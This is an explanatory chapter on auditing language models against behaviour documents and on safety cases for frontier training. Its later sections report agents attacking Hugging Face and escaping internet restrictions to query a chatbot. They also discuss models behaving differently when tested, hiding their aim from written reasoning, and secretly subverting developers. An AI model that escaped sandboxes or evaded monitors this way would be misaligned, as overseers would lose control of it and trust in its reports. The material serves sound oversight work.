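The steering network and the warehouse detector each have one job, and engineers can list the conditions in which they must do it. Engineers have no such list for a large language model, which is a neural network that takes in text, divided into tokens (words and parts of words), and predicts the next token. The model writes answers, programs and commands for other software by adding each prediction to the text and repeating the process. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and people use the same model for tasks as different as planning holidays and editing the code of medical devices.

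Suppose the warehouse buys an assistant based on such a model. Staff type requests, and the assistant can read the alarm's log, change the alarm's settings and write to suppliers. A supervisor types "Stop the false alarms". The assistant could ask the supplier for advice, make the detector less sensitive or switch off the camera. Nobody at the warehouse wrote a requirement for this request, so the only upper level to trace the assistant's action to is the model developer's general description of how the model should behave.

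### Behaviour documents as the upper level

OpenAI published the first version of its description, the Model Spec, in May 2024, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision. Anthropic has a similar document for its Claude models, called a constitution, and published a new version in January 2026.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec gives each instruction a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Users and developers can't override the hard rules, most of which are prohibitions. Defaults, such as the tone of an answer, apply until somebody asks for something else. For unclear cases, the Spec provides worked examples and lists of considerations. In the list on side effects, the model should avoid irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises and keep its actions in proportion to the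 task, but balance this against finishing quickly. These considerations count against switching off the camera, but two careful readers could still disagree about making the detector less sensitive.

OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people and calls it "an interface, not an implementation", so it resembles a set of high-level requirements. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for the model to learn from, and the document consists more of reasons than of rules.

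Both companies use their documents to produce training material. OpenAI's method, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues describe in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), has four steps.

1. A model receives a prompt together with the relevant rules, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A second model, which also sees the rules, grades the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
3. The developers train the model on these examples without the rules in the prompt, so that it learns to recall them.
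4. In reinforcement learning, a grading model that sees the rules rewards answers that comply.

At Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible answers. An auditor can read the constitution, inspect a sample of the examples and test the grader. The auditor can't trace the design any further, as with the detector, because no sentence of the constitution corresponds to particular weights. Much of what the model can do also comes from earlier training on a huge collection of text unrelated to the constitution.

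OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training lags behind changes to the document, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can also accidentally teach the opposite of a rule, and it can't cover every situation. Finally, a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. The first reason makes auditing harder, because a departure may be either a fault or a change that the developer hasn't yet trained into the model. The auditor should therefore ask which dated version of the document the developer used to train the model.

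### Searching the documents for contradictions

Inspectors can read a behaviour document like any other requirements, but some conflicts show up only in particular situations. For example, "complete the task" and "avoid unpleasant surprises" can conflict when a supervisor asks for fewer alarms, because removing alarms could let a problem go unnoticed. In the terms used for formal proof, the rules are realisable if every possible prompt has at least one answer that satisfies all of them. No tool can check this for rules written in ordinary language. Assigning levels of authority to the rules doesn't resolve every conflict, because two rules at the same level can conflict.

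*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a way to search for such conflicts by running models. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that each force a choice between two values, and collected answers from twelve leading models. Where the answers differed widely, the researchers looked for the cause in the specification. They found principles that contradict each other, wording that allows several interpretations, and rules too coarse to distinguish a good answer from a poor one.

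This resembles the check on labelling instructions, with models in place of the two inspectors. It also saves reading time, because models violated the document 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios with strong disagreement. If 2 in 100 ordinary scenarios contain a violation, a reviewer who reads 100 high-disagreement scenarios would find 10 to 26 that contain one.

Like the search for wrong labels, this search misses mistakes that all the models share. If all twelve models misinterpret a rule in the same way, they agree, and the scenario never reaches a reviewer. People should therefore also read some scenarios in which the models agree, particularly for rules that protect someone's safety.

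### Measuring models against the documents

*SpecEval* (2025) reports an automated comparison of 16 models from six developers against published behaviour documents. A language model writes test prompts for each statement in a document, the model under test answers them, and other models judge whether each answer complies. The study focused especially on whether a model complies with its developer's document when the developer's own model is the judge. It covered more than 100 statements and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

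Failing this test is informative, because the developer can hardly object to the judge. Passing is weaker evidence, because a judge and a model from the same company may have learned the same misreading. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 as the test writer, judge and test subject when they generated the prompts, so the prompts may expose GPT-4.1's weaknesses better than those of other models.

OpenAI has its own suite, Model Spec Evals, which covers as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports broad improvement over successive models, though a small part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer rules. The suite can reveal a rule that a model ignores, but it can't show that violations are rare. If a model passes all five independent examples for a rule, the tester can be 95% confident only that the violation rate is below 45%.

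All of this is testing, even though the expected results come from a written document. An auditor would have to trace backwards from the model to find behaviour that no rule explains.

### Tracing an answer to training data

One approach is to ask which training examples made the model give a particular answer. The single neuron from the retraining example shows the principle. Training it once on a picture of a crouching person caused a false alarm on a shadow. For one training step, the change in the shadow's output is the step size times the error on the crouching picture, times a measure of how similar the two inputs are:

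0.5 × 0.8 × (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.15 + 1) = 0.436.

This raises the output for the shadow from 0.05 to 0.49, as before. An engineer who saw only the false alarm could use the calculation to trace it back to the crouching picture.

Influence functions extend this idea to the whole of training. They estimate how an output f would change if a training example z had slightly more weight:

influence of z on f ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

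Here ∇f lists how the output changes with each weight of the network, ∇L(z) lists the same for the loss on z, and H describes how the loss on the whole dataset curves as the weights change. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues estimated how much individual training passages influenced the answers of models with up to 52 billion weights. The most influential 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total influence on the answers they examined. In a collection of 10 million passages, an auditor could read that top 1%, or 100,000 passages, and still miss more than half of the influence. The top passages often shared words with the prompt in small models, but in the largest they were more often related by theme, which makes the link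 harder to judge.

A passage can also influence a model's answer without containing it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues found that influence methods were better than ordinary text search at finding passages that affect the model's prediction, but worse at finding passages that state the fact. If the warehouse assistant switches off the camera, an influence method might point to thousands of forum posts about nuisance alarms. That would help the developer decide what to change, but an auditor could confirm the link only by having the model retrained without those posts.

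### Tracing an answer through the model

Other researchers look for the steps inside the model. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replace parts of a trained model with a substitute that has many more units, called features. Only a few features are active at a time, so people can often work out what each one responds to. For a given prompt, software draws a graph of how the active features affect each other and the answer. The researchers then change features in the original model to see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features for Texas. After they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

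That experiment is good evidence for one step in one answer, but the method leaves much of the model's computation unexplained. The substitute predicted the same next token as the original in about half of cases, and the researchers reported a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even the graphs for those prompts left out part of the computation, including how the model selects which earlier words to use. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours. The model dates from 2024, and newer methods may explain more.

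Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the model itself easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small models in which nearly all weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a simple task, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability, and for some tasks a person could follow every connection. But training a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model of equal ability.

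| Method | How much it accounts for | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 12% to 52% of the estimated influence, from 1% of the passages | Whether the passages look relevant; the effect itself only by retraining |
| Circuit tracing | Useful explanations for about a quarter of the prompts tried | Single steps, by changing features and running the model |
| Sparse models | Circuits for 20 simple coding tasks in small models | Every connection in the simplest circuits |

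These percentages measure different things, and none is a share of everything a model does in use. The circuit for closing quotations comes closest to a trace link, because a reviewer can compare it with a written description of the task. But the query that found `skip_dark_pictures` needed a complete list of functions, and none of these methods produces one for a language model. If an assistant switches off cameras only when a request contains a certain phrase, circuit tracing can reveal this behavior only after somebody has traced a prompt with that phrase.

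### Proofs relative to a model of the world

Proving how the whole network behaves is even further off, since some language models have several thousand times as many weights as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. There is also no formula that defines a harmless answer. Some researchers therefore propose proving properties of an AI system's effects instead. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes three components of these approaches.

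- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model, for example a limit on the probability of harm.

For the warehouse assistant, the world model would include the carts, the people, the alarm and the effect of each setting. The specification might be that the siren always sounds within 2 seconds of a person entering the zone. Without anyone needing to understand the assistant's weights, the verifier would then either prove that no sequence of commands from the assistant can violate this specification or block the commands for which it found no proof.

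Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof about a model is not a proof about the physical world, and that the most serious threats, such as engineered diseases, involve systems too complex to model well. A small error can indeed ruin a guarantee. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm in the model is at most one in a million over 1,000 steps. If the model's probabilities for what happens next can be wrong by up to 0.0001 at each step, the limit for the real warehouse is

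0.000001 + 1,000 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.1,

or about 10%. Measuring how well a model predicts isn't enough either. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, points out that errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning, the execution of an action and later updates.

The proponents reply that the world model need not be complete. It needs only as much detail as the specification and the use of the system require, and where possible it should overestimate what could happen. This is refinement applied to the surroundings:

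Beh(real warehouse) ⊆ Beh(world model).

If the model includes everything the real warehouse can do, a proof that no behaviour in the model causes harm also covers the real warehouse, with no error term to add. To make the model broad enough, engineers might give carts a stopping distance anywhere between 1 and 3 metres instead of predicting the exact distance. But if they also allow a person to appear anywhere at any moment, the verifier will never let a cart move. Engineers still have to justify the claim that real behaviour stays within the model, as they did for the camera's delivery time.

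Another reply is that machines could learn models that tools can analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a symbolic model alongside a predictive one and correct it as they go. It cites earlier results in which researchers could measure the error introduced by this kind of simplification, but the combined system remains a proposal.

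Harm is harder to specify than movement. The assistant can also mislead a supplier, reveal a colleague's medical history or give bad advice, and no list of equations distinguishes these messages from acceptable ones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines a specification as a property that people want the system to have, so developers can start with narrow specifications and combine several. This approach is reasonable for the alarm's settings, where the harm depends on equipment that engineers can describe. It helps little with advice, whose effect depends on what the reader does next.

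The approach is therefore most promising where a model's output goes to a machine or is a program with a machine-checked proof, because the model's own reasoning matters much less in those cases.

### What OpenAI proposes to show before training continues

Developers have meanwhile turned to a looser form of argument, the safety case, also called an assurance case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie safety cases to deployment in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models use them for decisions about development as well as deployment.

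OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to reinforcement learning. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any such training run of a frontier model continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines followed a series of incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment.

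That limit makes the argument easier, because a model in training runs on the developer's own computers, inside a sandbox that is supposed to cut it off from everything else. A model in public use can encounter almost any situation. The table sorts the main measures by the kind of check they involve.

| Measure | Kind of check |
|---|---|
| People and AI agents review training data and repair faulty training tasks | Inspection |
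| A colleague writes a report against the safety case, and the training team must answer it | Inspection of the argument |
| The developer can identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading | Forward tracing |
| Researchers look for the cause of misaligned behaviour by removing or rerunning parts of the process | Backward tracing, by experiment |
| The developer keeps agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter | Records that tracing needs |
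| Evaluations measure alignment and whether the model notices that it is being tested | Test |
| Attackers, including AI models, try to break out of the sandbox | Test |
| Software watches the run and pauses it if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time | Safety monitor |

The report against the safety case is one of the better ideas because, as in perspective-based reading, its author has a different task from the people defending the case. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the case then goes to senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Both that article and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* report a requirement to find all later uses of a misaligned model. This is ordinary change impact analysis. If a faulty model graded its successor's answers, the successor's training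 is suspect too.

None of these measures is a formal proof, but the sandbox would suit one because it consists of conventional software and engineers can write down its most important property, that no message from inside reaches an address outside. An agent violated this property in September, when it got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models attack the barriers. If the attacks fail, OpenAI knows only that these models found no way out. An analysis of the network's configuration could cover every permitted route, but it would miss faults in the hardware or in software outside its scope.

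In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) considers the guidelines far better than current practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. He worries, among other things, that the guidelines depend on listing the risks. Paul and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their argument for the runway system, even though that system had a single function.

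In November, OpenAI engaged four outside organisations to assess its safeguards. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of models during training. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists the four claims Apollo will assess.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Inspection of training data, graders and records |
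| Strong evaluations and attacks do not provoke subversion | Tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Search of records |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Tests of the monitors |

An assessor can treat these claims as a satisfaction argument and ask what they jointly assume. The tests are weak evidence if the model detects them and behaves differently, and so is the search of records if the model's written reasoning omits its real aim. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth claim. The inspection can show that no grader openly rewarded subversion, but the model may still have learned it from something the inspectors thought harmless.

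OpenAI has since suggested that the whole industry tie progress to evidence of this kind. On 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it proposed that developers show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with whether they can reliably monitor a model. To compare models, they would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. If a model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

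perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens in a text, its perplexity on them is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower value means better prediction. If perplexity were used like an assurance level, stricter evidence would be required as it fell. But unlike an assurance level, perplexity doesn't reflect the harm a failure could do. Two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in the damage they could cause if one only answers questions and the other can change an alarm's settings.
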